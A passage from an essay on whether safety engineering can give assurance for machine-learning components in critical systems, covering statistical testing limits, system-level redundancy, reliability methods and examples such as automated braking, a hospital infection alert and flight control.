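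A more pessimistic view is that no new discipline can provide hard assurance on a statistical basis. Butler and Finelli's argument about flight software applies even more strongly to a learned model. Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but engineers can at least add an argument from the design when the software is conventional. They have no such argument for a large network, and the available proofs cover only tiny changes to small images. The committee partly agrees. It finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. It calls for components that keep a verified accuracy throughout their operational domain, though nobody has yet shown how to build one for open roads.

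The pessimists are right about components, but standards apply to the risk of the whole system. In the braking example, a car can stop reliably even if its network has a high error rate, as long as something simpler detects the obstacle. This fails when only the learned component can recognise the danger, as with a pedestrian who is hard to see on radar. How much a critical system can rely on a learned component therefore depends largely on whether the danger can be detected in another way.

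Pan and colleagues, who studied the autonomous test cars in California, are among those who think reliability engineering can be adapted to learned components. Engineers have long used failure records, stress tests and redundancy for parts that fail at random, and these methods don't require understanding how a component works internally. The comparison with such parts works well for estimating how often a system fails under known conditions. It works less well for redundancy, since networks trained on similar data can fail on the same inputs, and for accelerated tests, since there is no general law to base them on.

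Other critics think the main problem is that AI developers ignore what safety engineers already know. Paterson and colleagues complain that people ask whether a technology is safe, when safety depends on the system around it and the setting in which people use it. Many of the National Academies' proposals are likewise old practices from other industries. Three that need no breakthrough in machine learning are independent test teams, a body that investigates accidents and near misses, as in aviation, and a duty on manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into wide use.

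Much of this disagreement is about different levels of risk. For the infection alert, a hospital could build much of its safety argument with existing methods. It could analyse the hazards, test the alert on its own patients, keep the old alarm as a backup and investigate every missed infection. A miss rate of 1 in 100 might be a clear improvement on current care, and the hospital could measure it. The same methods would not support a claim that a learned flight controller fails once in a billion hours, so the pessimists' objection still applies to that claim.
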